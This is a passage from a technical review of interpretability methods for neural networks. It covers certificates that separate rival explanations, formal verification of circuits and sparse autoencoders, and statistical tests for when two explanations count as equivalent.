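Khanzadeh and colleagues designed a method called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS) that ends in such a certificate. They place it in a statistical tradition that includes Box and Hill (1967), who designed sequences of experiments to distinguish rival mechanistic models, and Atkinson and Fedorov (1975), whose designs choose the experiment that a rival model fits worst. ISS stops when there are no explanations left to separate, whereas modern methods in this tradition often stop when the budget runs out.

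The method needs a candidate set, a list of allowed interventions and a cost for each one. The cost measures how far the intervention departs from what the experimenter originally observed, for example by counting the variables it changes. The separation cost of two explanations A and B is the cost of the cheapest test that separates them:

$$k(A, B) = \min_{q \in W_{AB}} c(q)$$

Here $W_{AB}$ is the set of separating tests, as before, and $c(q)$ is the cost of test $q$. If the set is empty, the separation cost is infinite. The experimenter also chooses a radius $R$, the highest cost that the certificate should cover. ISS then works as follows:

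1. Start with every candidate that fits the observations so far.
2. Find the cheapest allowed intervention for which at least two remaining candidates predict different outputs.
3. If there is none with a cost of $R$ or less, stop and issue the certificate.
4. Otherwise, run the intervention on the network, discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output, and go back to step 2.

If this process discards every candidate, none of the original explanations was right.

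### A run with 64 candidates

The simpler of Khanzadeh and colleagues' two experiments is small enough to follow by hand. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink, and a digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left digit if it is small and the right digit if it is large. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is large. The network separately reduces each digit to a single 0 or 1, its "percept", which is supposed to record whether the digit is large.

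In every image the auditor observes, large digits are red and small ones are green. A percept could therefore track any of four things:

| Percept tracks | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both (large and red) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either (large or red) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary images fall only in the first and last columns, where all four rows match. Each of the three digits has four possibilities, so there are 64 candidates.

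Suppose the pointer is a red 7, the left digit a green 2 and the right digit a red 9, so the network outputs 1. Recolouring a digit counts as one edit, and so does swapping it for a digit of the other size in the same ink. If we recolour the 9 green, the output stays at 1 if the right percept tracks shape or either, and drops to 0 if it tracks colour or both. Swapping the original red 9 for a red 3 then shows which of the remaining two it tracks. The same two edits to the 7 identify the pointer's percept, because the output drops to 0 whenever the pointer selects the green 2 instead.

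Editing the 2 alone has no effect, since the pointer selects the 9. To test the left percept, we must also edit the pointer, so the test needs two edits. We recolour the pointer if its percept tracks colour and swap it if its percept tracks shape. Two such tests leave a single candidate, for a total of six tests. No method can guarantee to distinguish 64 candidates with fewer than six yes-or-no answers.

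But if the pointer's percept tracks "either", only a small green pointer selects the left digit. Making the pointer small and green takes two edits, and testing the left percept takes a third. With $R = 2$, ISS stops with four candidates that differ only in what the left percept tracks and have a separation cost of 3. The certificate guarantees that they agree on every intervention with a cost of 2 or less, but doesn't identify the right one.

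### What the certificate guarantees

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the true explanation is among the initial candidates, every candidate left when ISS stops correctly predicts the network's output for every allowed intervention within the radius. The true explanation never makes a wrong prediction, so ISS never discards it. When ISS stops, no allowed intervention within the radius separates any two remaining candidates, so they all make the same predictions as the true explanation. If the list of candidates is finite, ISS must eventually stop, because each test removes at least one.

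The stopping condition depends only on what the surviving candidates predict, so anyone can check it without knowing which candidate is true. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the order of the tests. An experimenter who picks separating tests at random gets an equally valid certificate but has to run more tests.

The program must consider every candidate, because if it checks only a sample, two remaining candidates outside the sample may still disagree. This is difficult when explanations contain continuous quantities, since there are then infinitely many candidates. ISS handles this case by solving optimisation problems called mixed-integer linear programs to find the highest and lowest outputs that any remaining candidate predicts for an intervention.

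Continuous outputs also need a tolerance $\varepsilon$, since almost any two candidates will differ slightly. An intervention counts as a separating test only if two candidates' predictions for it differ by more than $\varepsilon$. After running it, ISS keeps the candidates whose predictions lie within $\eta$ of the measured output, where $\eta$ is the largest possible measurement error. The theorem then guarantees that every survivor is within $\varepsilon$ of the true explanation. If $2\eta$ is less than $\varepsilon$, ISS never has to repeat a test, because the survivors' predictions for it differ by at most $2\eta$.

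### Auditing networks for shape and hue

The main experiment used the same task, but the ink's hue varied continuously from green (0) to red (1). In the observed images, hues were between 0.75 and 1 for large digits and between 0 and 0.25 for small digits. Each recolouring had a weight equal to the change in hue, and each swap had a weight of 1.

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks on ten images each. Nine had learned the task from images in which hue matched size always, usually or half the time. Six had been trained to use a known mixture of shape and hue. The other three were "bypass" networks, built so that none of the candidate explanations was true.

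Ordinary accuracy did not show which feature the networks used. Networks trained on images in which hue always matched size learned to use hue, and they scored 100% on new images of the same kind. But the intended explanation, that they used shape, was wrong by more than the tolerance for 32% of interventions with a cost of 1 or less.

For the 15 networks other than the bypass ones, ISS needed an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 allowed interventions per image, with a radius of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05 in the output probability. Their total cost averaged 4.0. Picking separating tests at random raised this to 5.3, and picking any allowed intervention at random raised it to 33.9. So most of the reduction came from skipping interventions on which the candidates agreed, and choosing the lowest-cost separating test added relatively little. At this radius the allowed interventions were all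 recolourings, because the cost of a swap is too high.

The true explanation was among the candidates for 144 of these networks' 150 images. For those images, the researchers did 1,728 runs, combining three ways of choosing interventions, two radii, and audits with and without interventions inside the network. They then checked the certificates by running every allowed intervention, and all 1,728 were correct. This check makes a programming error less likely, though the theorem is proved and doesn't need the support. For the other six images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

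These networks were unusually easy to audit. Each percept was a single unit in a known place, so the researchers didn't have to search for an alignment.

### An error that every candidate shares

In the bypass networks, a second route from the pointer determined the choice between the left and right digits, independently of the pointer's percept. According to every candidate explanation, however, the percept controlled the choice. This looked correct on ordinary images because the percept and the second route gave the same result. The certificates were also correct when the only interventions allowed were edits to the image.

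They failed when ISS could also set the pointer's percept directly. At $R = 1$, 97% of these runs ended in a void certificate, meaning that a survivor was wrong about some intervention within the radius, and nothing in the runs revealed this.

The image with the red 7, green 2 and red 9 shows how this happens. Suppose all three digits are read by colour, but the pointer's percept has no effect. If we flip that percept from 1 to 0 and change nothing else, all 64 candidates predict that the network will select the green 2 and output 0. The network still outputs 1, so this intervention refutes all of them. ISS never runs it because the candidates all predict the same output.

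ISS can also draw false conclusions from the tests it does run. To test the left percept, it may flip the pointer's percept and recolour the 2 red. The output is 1, which comes from the 9, but under every candidate it would come from the 2. ISS therefore keeps only "colour" and "either" for the left percept. It then flips the pointer's percept and swaps the 2 for a green 8. The output is again 1, which leaves only "either". ISS certifies "either", although the left percept tracks colour. Khanzadeh and colleagues traced the same kind of mistake in one of their bypass networks.

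More separating tests can favour some candidate explanations over others, but they can't refute an assumption that all the candidates make. Rival circuits for a language model may share such an error. For example, if two circuits both leave out the same backup head, a test of that head may not separate them.

One remedy is to run some interventions without regard to whether the candidates disagree. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of the void certificates. Choosing every intervention at random from the start rejected the whole candidate set in 97% of runs, although on the other networks that strategy was many times more expensive. How many checks are enough depends on how often the shared error matters. If the survivors are wrong about 5% of the allowed interventions, it takes about 60 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching them. (Passing the checks is only statistical evidence that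 the candidates are adequate.)

A more direct remedy is to add candidates that deny the shared assumption. If the pointer's percept had no effect under one candidate, flipping that percept would have been a separating test. A researcher could routinely add such a candidate for every variable, but this would catch only the errors that someone anticipates.

### When a cheap test is hard to find

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two explanations have a separating test below a given cost is NP-complete. Checking a proposed test is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one when one exists. The result holds even if every variable is binary and depends on at most two others, and every change costs the same.

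Any logical formula with many true-or-false inputs can be turned into a pair of rival explanations. Under explanation A, the network computes the formula with a series of logic gates. Explanation B has the same gates, except that the last one always outputs 0. If the experimenter can set only the inputs, A and B predict different outputs exactly when the inputs make the formula true. A separating test is therefore a setting of the inputs that satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. With 20 inputs there are about a million settings to try, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

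The problem becomes manageable if each intervention can set only a few variables, because a program can then list every possible intervention. With 100 binary variables, there are 20,000 ways to set one or two of them, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to set exactly ten.

Deciding whether any separating test exists also becomes easy if the experimenter can set and read every variable and each variable depends on only a few others. The program compares the explanations one variable at a time. If they give different rules for a variable, the experimenter can set its inputs to values for which the rules disagree, and then read the variable. In the example above, this means setting the last gate's two inputs so that A predicts 1 and B predicts 0. This is a strong argument for intervening inside a network, though ordinary inputs might never produce those values. Finding the test that changes the fewest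 variables can still be hard, because changing a few earlier variables may produce the same values as setting each input directly.

Hardness in the worst case doesn't mean that every search is slow. In the audit with continuous hues, a typical run took 0.3 seconds.

### Certified circuits

ISS checks a list of interventions, but the inputs in a continuous range can't all be listed. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove claims about circuits over such ranges using a neural network verifier. Given a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, this program tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the range, though it may run out of time.

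To test a circuit, they join a copy of it to the full network and ask the verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. They prove two kinds of guarantee:

- Input robustness means that the circuit matches the network for every input within a small distance of some chosen images, while everything outside the circuit stays at a fixed value, such as zero.
- Patching robustness means that the circuit matches the network on the chosen images whatever activations the parts outside it take, as long as some input in a given range produces those activations.

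To find circuits, they used a greedy search that removes one part at a time. One version checked each removal on a few images, and the other required a proof. These are the results for input robustness:

| Task | Parts in the network | Image-checked circuits that were robust | Average size, image-checked | Average size, proved | Average time per proved circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
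| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search that checked circuits on images took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed on inputs very close to the images they had passed on. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by ordinary ablation passed the test for patching robustness, depending on the task and on whether the ablation used zeros or averages.

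The guarantee is limited. For handwritten digits, the proof covered changes of at most 0.01 per pixel and allowed the circuit's score for the correct digit to differ from the network's by up to 2. If the other scores stay the same, a difference of 2 changes the odds of that digit by a factor of about 7. The condition doesn't limit the other scores, so a circuit can meet it and still give a different answer from the network. Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition that preserves at least half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up. The proved circuits then averaged 12 neurons, compared with 5 for the image-checked ones.

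Covering a wider range makes the circuits less informative. When pixels could change by 0.05, the proved circuits for handwritten digits averaged 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, too many to explain much about how it works.

#### Rival circuits with the same certificate

A proof that a circuit matches the network doesn't rule out other circuits. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts whose values the network combines with XOR:

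| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | 0 |

Here $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The repeated values cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit with only part 1 computes this exactly, and so does a circuit with parts 2 and 4. No part could be removed from either circuit. A verifier would certify both, and no ordinary input separates them.

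Both circuits also pass if the parts outside them all take their values from a single other input, because those values cancel too, but they fail if different parts can take values from different inputs. For instance, copying part 2 from an input where $x_1$ is 1 and part 3 from an input where $x_1$ is 0 changes the output of the circuit that contains only part 1. So whether the two circuits pass depends on which joint interventions the proof covers.

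Two certified circuits for a real network may not agree closely with each other. If each circuit's score stays within 2 of the network's, the two circuits' scores can differ by up to 4. To compare the circuits, a researcher could join them to each other, instead of joining one to the network, and use the verifier to check whether any input in the range separates them.

Hadad and colleagues can sometimes prove that no circuit smaller than the one they found would work. They look for sets of parts whose removal breaks the network, because every working circuit must contain at least one part from each such set. If the sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, then every working circuit needs d and at least one other part, so none has fewer than two. In some of their runs on handwritten digits, the circuit they found was as small as such a bound allows.

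The argument works only if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Ordinary ablation doesn't guarantee this, since some heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit counteract others. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patches cover at least the same inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs is also allowed. Even then, the bound rules out only smaller rivals, so others of the same size may exist.

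### Replacement networks for language models

Language models are too large for current verifiers to handle whole, but a verifier can work on one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for replacement networks, the simpler networks from which researchers often read their explanations. Some were sparse autoencoders, and others were transcoders, which use the same kind of features to imitate part of a layer's computation. An explanation based on these features describes the language model only if the replacement computes roughly what the model does.

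Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, paraphrased each one, and recorded the activations at a chosen word. They defined a box in which each activation can vary independently between its lowest and highest recorded values. The verifier works out what outputs the model's layer and the replacement can produce anywhere in the box, then returns an upper limit on their difference, which may be too high but never too low. A separate search for the point in the box where the outputs differ most gives a lower limit, so the true maximum lies between the two.

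#### Features that change under paraphrase

They first took a measurement that involves no proof, searching each box in five language models for a point that changed as many of the 20 most active features as possible. When the box came from replacing one word with a synonym, an average of roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained, depending on the model and the replacement. When it came from rewriting the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 remained.

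In Ladner and Althoff's main example, the sentence asks how "someone" could culture a sample, and the paraphrase changes "someone" to "somebody". The search found a point at which all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight. However, the search could move activations anywhere in the range it was given, so it may have found a point that no sentence produces. Ladner and Althoff therefore overstate the result when they present it as a synonym changing the interpretation. Interventions that push activations outside their normal range have the same problem.

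Some of the changes in the features may also be accurate, because features that describe the model's computation should change when it does. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

#### What the proofs establish

For the sparse autoencoder in an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that the typical error in any one activation stays below 1 throughout the box, which is about how much paraphrasing changed the model's own activations. The proven limits were much higher in later layers. The worst errors that the search found also grew, so the verifier's overestimation can't fully explain the increase.

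Retraining a sparse autoencoder in the middle of GPT-2, with a penalty on the range of errors that the verifier couldn't rule out, reduced the proved limit on the error by about 90%. The limit was still around 50 for the typical sentence, even though no activation in the typical box varied by more than 0.69 from its midpoint. The true errors may be far smaller, but the proof still allows errors large enough to make the features useless as an explanation.

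Retraining also made the autoencoder less accurate close to ordinary inputs. When activations could vary by only 0.01, the proved limit rose from 11 to 30. Across the paraphrase boxes, the verifier could prove that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20, but it could not prove this for the others.

Even with a perfect match, we would still have to choose between explanations. Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations from different features, and Ladner and Althoff cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. A proof about reconstruction error can't establish which set of features, if either, corresponds to steps in the model's computation.

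### The distance to large language models

The layer-by-layer method works on real but small language models. Ladner and Althoff obtained limits for sparse autoencoders in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, including one autoencoder with 131,072 features. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

These proofs don't yet combine into a proof about a whole model. That would require every possible output of one layer to fall inside the box where the next layer's proof holds. In the middle of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would weaken the limit on the error and could require larger boxes in later layers. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining the language model to make its layers easier to verify, but the guarantee would then apply to the retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining.

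Methods that deal with circuits or rival algorithms are further from working on language models. Hadad and colleagues' largest network had 72 parts, and their network for handwritten digits had 10,479 parameters. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and frontier models are far larger. ISS would also need a list of allowed interventions short enough to check and a way to locate each explanation's variables, which language models often spread over many units.

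Faster verifiers and better alignments could help with these problems, but they would not ensure that the true explanation is among the candidates. The researchers built the networks so that the percepts had only 64 possible combinations. Nobody has a comparable list of the algorithms a language model might be running.

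## When a failed search supports calling two explanations equivalent

Most searches end when the researcher runs out of time or computing power, without a proof that no difference exists. The researcher knows only that the two explanations agreed on the tests that were run. Whether that justifies calling them equivalent depends on what "equivalent" means and on how likely the search was to find any difference that existed.

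### Three meanings of "equivalent"

People use the word for three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What refutes it | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same outputs | One input with different predicted outputs | A check of every input, a proof, or a random sample that limits how often the outputs differ |
| Same predictions for every intervention in a stated class, within a tolerance | One allowed intervention on which the predictions differ by more than the tolerance | The same kinds of evidence, gathered over interventions |
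| Same algorithm | A step in one explanation with no counterpart in the other | An agreed level of detail, and a translation that matches the steps of one explanation to those of the other |

He and colleagues built two small systems to show that identical outputs can come from different mechanisms. In one, each of four noisy units receives input from all the others. In the other, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it. At the delay they chose, the two systems have exactly the same output probabilities for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by setting the input and reading the output, even with unlimited trials. But recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

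Trained language models also differ in this way. Three models from one family name countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest set of attention heads that reliably carries the answer has two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion.

The claim about interventions is stronger, and it's the one that certificates and random tests can support. It means little unless the researcher names the class of interventions and the tolerance, because almost any two explanations agree on some class.

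### What makes two descriptions the same algorithm

Showing that two explanations describe the same algorithm requires a definition of "same". In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define it by an explanation's implementations, meaning the networks it correctly describes. Two explanations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. For approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva define a distance between implementations and find the implementation of one explanation that lies farthest from any implementation of the other. That distance must be below a chosen $\varepsilon$.

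On this definition, two explanations can both be right about a network without being equivalent. For example, a network could run bubble sort and mergesort side by side and average their answers. Both algorithms would describe part of what it does. But a network that runs only bubble sort doesn't implement mergesort, so the two algorithms have different sets of implementations.

The definition works only at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose the level freely, any two networks with the same outputs on a task come out as equivalent. Their proof uses three constructions:

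- Describe each network as a single step from input to output. The two descriptions are then identical.
- Build a third network that runs both networks in parallel and averages their outputs. Both of the original circuits are then valid simplified descriptions of it.
- If each circuit contains a variable that affects nothing, store all the intermediate values of one circuit in the other's unused variable. A single real number can encode any list of real numbers, so this counts as a perfect translation.

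The last construction resembles the way a defender of an explanation can refit an alignment after every failure. Preventing it also requires researchers to fix the level of detail and the permitted alignments before they make any comparisons.

### Renamings and rivals out of reach

When two explanations agree on every allowed test, one may be a renaming of the other. The researcher can show this by writing down a translation between their variables and checking that it holds under interventions. Changing a variable and then translating must give the same result as translating and then making the corresponding change. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 throughout an explanation, for example, passes this check. No future experiment on those variables will separate two explanations related in this way.

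Other pairs agree only because the test that would separate them is missing from the list. Suppose a bit passes through two noisy relays. Under one explanation, the first relay copies it correctly 90% of the time and the second 70% of the time. The rival reverses the two figures. Either way, the bit arrives unchanged 66% of the time, so recordings of the two ends can't separate the explanations however long they run. If the experimenter sets the bit between the relays by hand, it arrives unchanged 70% of the time under one explanation and 90% under the other.

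He and colleagues prove a version of this for networks of noisy units that each compute whether an odd number of their inputs are active. A unit that is right with probability $p$ has a fidelity of $2p - 1$. However long the experimenter records the other units, they can learn only the product of the hidden units' fidelities, not the individual values, but setting one hidden unit once removes this ambiguity.

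Some tests are left out of a search because the investigator isn't allowed to run them, and others because they would take too much computation. An outside auditor who uses a model through its provider's website doesn't have permission to read or change its activations. The provider does, but even in GPT-2 small there are too many sets of eleven attention heads to test removing each one. In both cases, the accurate conclusion is that the explanations are indistinguishable with the access and budget available. It also helps to name the easiest excluded test that would separate them, because somebody else may be able to run it.

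### What a run of random tests rules out

Suppose two explanations predict different outcomes on a fraction $\rho$ of all tests. One test drawn at random has a probability of $1 - \rho$ of missing the difference, and $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1 - \rho)^n$$

If $\rho$, the fraction of tests on which the explanations differ, is 1%, the chance of seeing no difference falls below 5% at 299 random tests. So after 299 random tests without a difference, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the explanations differ on less than 1% of tests. The confidence refers to the procedure, which would give this result less than 5% of the time if the true fraction were 1% or more.

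| Fraction to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers matter most for rival circuits, where every test means running the network.

Better statistics won't reduce the count much. He and colleagues prove that any procedure that is sure to establish a true claim, and that wrongly asserts a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

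$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

tests. Here $D^*$ is the average evidence that one test provides against the closest possibility under which the claim is false, measured as a KL divergence. If the explanations never differ, the closest such possibility is that they differ on exactly 1% of tests. Then $D^*$ is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01005, and the minimum is 298. If they actually differ on 0.5% of tests, $D^*$ is much smaller, and showing that the fraction is below 1% takes at least 1,900 tests on average.

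A limit on how often two explanations differ does not limit how much they differ when they do. When outputs are probabilities, the researcher can instead put an upper limit on a high percentile of the divergence between them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated the sample sizes for comparing a circuit with its full model, and the same calculation applies to two circuits. With 1,049 independent samples, the sixth-largest divergence is at or above the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. For the indirect-object circuit with unrestricted pairs, the 99th percentile in their sample was 9.25, but the largest divergence was 14.64, so the top 1% included much worse failures.

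The samples also have to be independent. Many of the million pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested share an input, so for these guarantees they counted them as only 1,000 samples. Researchers who build thousands of base-source pairs from a few dozen prompts should reduce their sample count in a similar way.

Finally, a disagreement rate such as "1% of tests" depends on which tests are run. Asiaee compressed a digit classifier by keeping the 256 of 512 neurons whose activations varied most. When each of those neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, the compressed network agreed with the original on 99.0% of interventions. When the chance was 50%, they agreed on only 68.9%. Someone who tested only the 10% setting could reasonably have called the two networks nearly equivalent, but that conclusion would have been wrong for the 50% setting.

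### Why an adversarial search gives no such bound

The formula works because each random test has a known chance of finding a difference. That chance is unknown for a gradient search, which follows a score from one input to the next and may never go near the inputs where the explanations differ. If they differ only on prompts with an unusual word order, a search that replaces one word at a time could run for weeks without reaching one. Ten thousand steps of a failed search therefore don't count as ten thousand random tests, and may provide less evidence than a hundred.

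An adversarial search can find differences that random testing would almost certainly miss. If two explanations differ on one test in a billion, a random sampler needs about three billion tests for a 95% chance of hitting one. A search guided by a helpful score might find one in a few thousand steps. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, a greedy search exposed a large gap that random removals had missed.

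It makes sense to spend part of the budget on each and report the results separately. Asiaee's weighting method can combine them into one valid estimate, but in one of Asiaee's experiments, mixing in targeted interventions raised the number of tests needed to certify 90% fidelity from 64 to 131. Targeting was more useful for finding failures than for certifying networks that rarely fail.

### Equivalence within a margin

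Researchers often compare explanations by their average scores and report that the difference is "not significant". This is weak evidence of equivalence, because a small or noisy experiment can produce the same result even when the explanations differ.

In one of Asiaee's comparisons, two ways of compressing the digit classifier differed in fidelity by 3.3 percentage points. A simple but crude method gave a range of −3.4 to 10.0 points for the true difference, which includes zero. A sharper method narrowed the range to 1.7 to 4.9 points. A researcher who used only the crude method would have reported no significant difference between two networks that do differ.

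Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the data have to overturn, is that the difference is large enough to matter. If $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\delta$ is the margin, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: |\Delta| \geq \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

The standard procedure runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that $\Delta$ is $\delta$ or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is $-\delta$ or less. The result supports equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that running two tests requires no correction here, because at most one of the hypotheses can be true. At the 5% level, the procedure gives the same result as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. *Equivalence testing and run-count design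 for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting that interval next to the margin, so that readers can see how the result would change with a different margin.

Under this procedure, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. The interval for the difference between Asiaee's two compressed networks, 1.7 to 4.9 points, excludes zero but lies within a five-point margin, so with that margin the networks differ significantly but still count as equivalent.

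The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction loss. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from its data and therefore describes them only as limits on how large an effect could be. One effect was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could exclude only effects of 0.43 or more, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

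#### Average scores are the wrong thing to compare

Even a correct equivalence test can mislead if it compares the explanations' IIA. Suppose A and B each predict the network's yes-or-no output correctly on 90% of tests but are never wrong on the same test. Their scores are identical, but they contradict each other on 20% of tests. More data would only make the researcher more confident that the scores are equal.

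The statistical test should concern how often the two explanations disagree. This rate can't be negative, so a single one-sided test is enough. The run of 299 tests without a disagreement is an example with a margin of 1%. If the researcher decides beforehand to tolerate one disagreement, the number of tests needed rises to 473.

### Circuit tests and their null hypotheses

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, brought formal hypothesis tests to circuits. They wrote down three properties of an ideal circuit and made each one a null hypothesis:

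- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other, so that the circuit does better on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing an edge from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

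They tested six circuits, including two in networks that a compiler had built from known programs:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes, because failing a circuit requires evidence against it, while a circuit passes whenever the data don't refute it. On ten inputs, a circuit would fail a test of equivalence with these limits only if it outscored the model at least nine times or at most once. A circuit that outscored the model on 75% of all inputs would pass about three times in four. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.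 Reversing the null hypothesis would fix this, because a circuit would then pass only if the data supported equivalence. A circuit that outscores the model on half of all inputs would need to be tested on roughly 210 inputs to have an 80% chance of passing.

The equivalence test also measures only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input fails, while one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest passes.

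Shi and colleagues' two more flexible tests put the burden of proof on the circuit, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than a random one. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. These results are good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, but two rival circuits could both pass the tests. For example, Shi and colleagues could delete about half the edges of the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, so the full and halved circuits are one such pair.

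#### Newer tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a null hypothesis in which the explanation comes from random computation. The researcher applies the same interpretability method to networks with randomised weights and counts how often the resulting explanation fits at least as well as the original. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A small p-value rules out an explanation that would have fitted anything, but it doesn't show which of two explanations is better when both beat chance.

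He and colleagues instead assume that the claim under test is false until they have enough evidence to reject that assumption. They compared this with the usual practice of estimating a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and drawing the conclusion directly from the estimate. Under the usual practice, claims that were false by half a percentage point were declared true 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Under their procedure, none of these claims were declared true in 3,600 audits of the language models.

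They also needed far more interventions to show that no set of heads of a given size could carry an answer than to find a set that could. A single working set of $k$ heads proves that at most $k$ are needed, and in most cases finding one took fairly few interventions. Proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs.

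The same asymmetry applies to rival explanations. One separating test shows that they differ, but calling them equivalent is a claim about every test in the class.

### Measuring the search with planted differences

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. A run of random tests is severe for differences that occur above a known frequency. The severity of an adversarial search is unknown until someone measures it.

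A researcher can measure it by planting differences and recording how many the search finds:

1. Build networks from known programs, so that the correct explanation is certain.
2. Pair each correct explanation with an altered one. Make some of the alterations matter on one test in a hundred and others on one in a million.
3. Add some pairs that are only renamings, to see how often the search reports a difference that isn't there.
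4. Run the search with the settings and budget used on the real network. Whoever runs it shouldn't know which pairs differ.
5. Report the share of differences found at each level of rarity.

A search that finds all 20 planted differences could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it finds 100 out of 100, that upper limit falls to 3%.

These figures determine how much a failed search should change anyone's mind. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that two explanations differ or don't. If the search finds 90% of such differences, its failure lowers the probability of a difference from 50% to 9%. If it finds only 20%, the probability falls to 44%, and the search has achieved very little. (Mayo's own account doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, but it gives the same reason to distrust the weaker search.)

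#### A test with six known programs

Sun and Toneva's networks would be a good starting point. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count or look for duplicates. For each program, they trained 100 networks of different sizes to follow its steps, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy.

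They used these networks to check Congruity, a method that compares two networks without first explaining either. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, and measures how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks run the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be no closer to it than the other network is. A score of 1 means the method can't distinguish a network's variants from the other network, and 0 means it always can.

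Networks built from the same program scored high. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. So the method detects large differences easily, but someone has to decide whether 0.43 is high enough to count two programs as the same algorithm. Planting differences of various sizes would help set that cutoff.

Sun and Toneva also applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. As in equivalence testing, their null hypothesis is that the two models do not share an interpretation. But similar activations are indirect evidence about an algorithm, and they don't show which algorithm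 it is.

#### How far the measurement carries over

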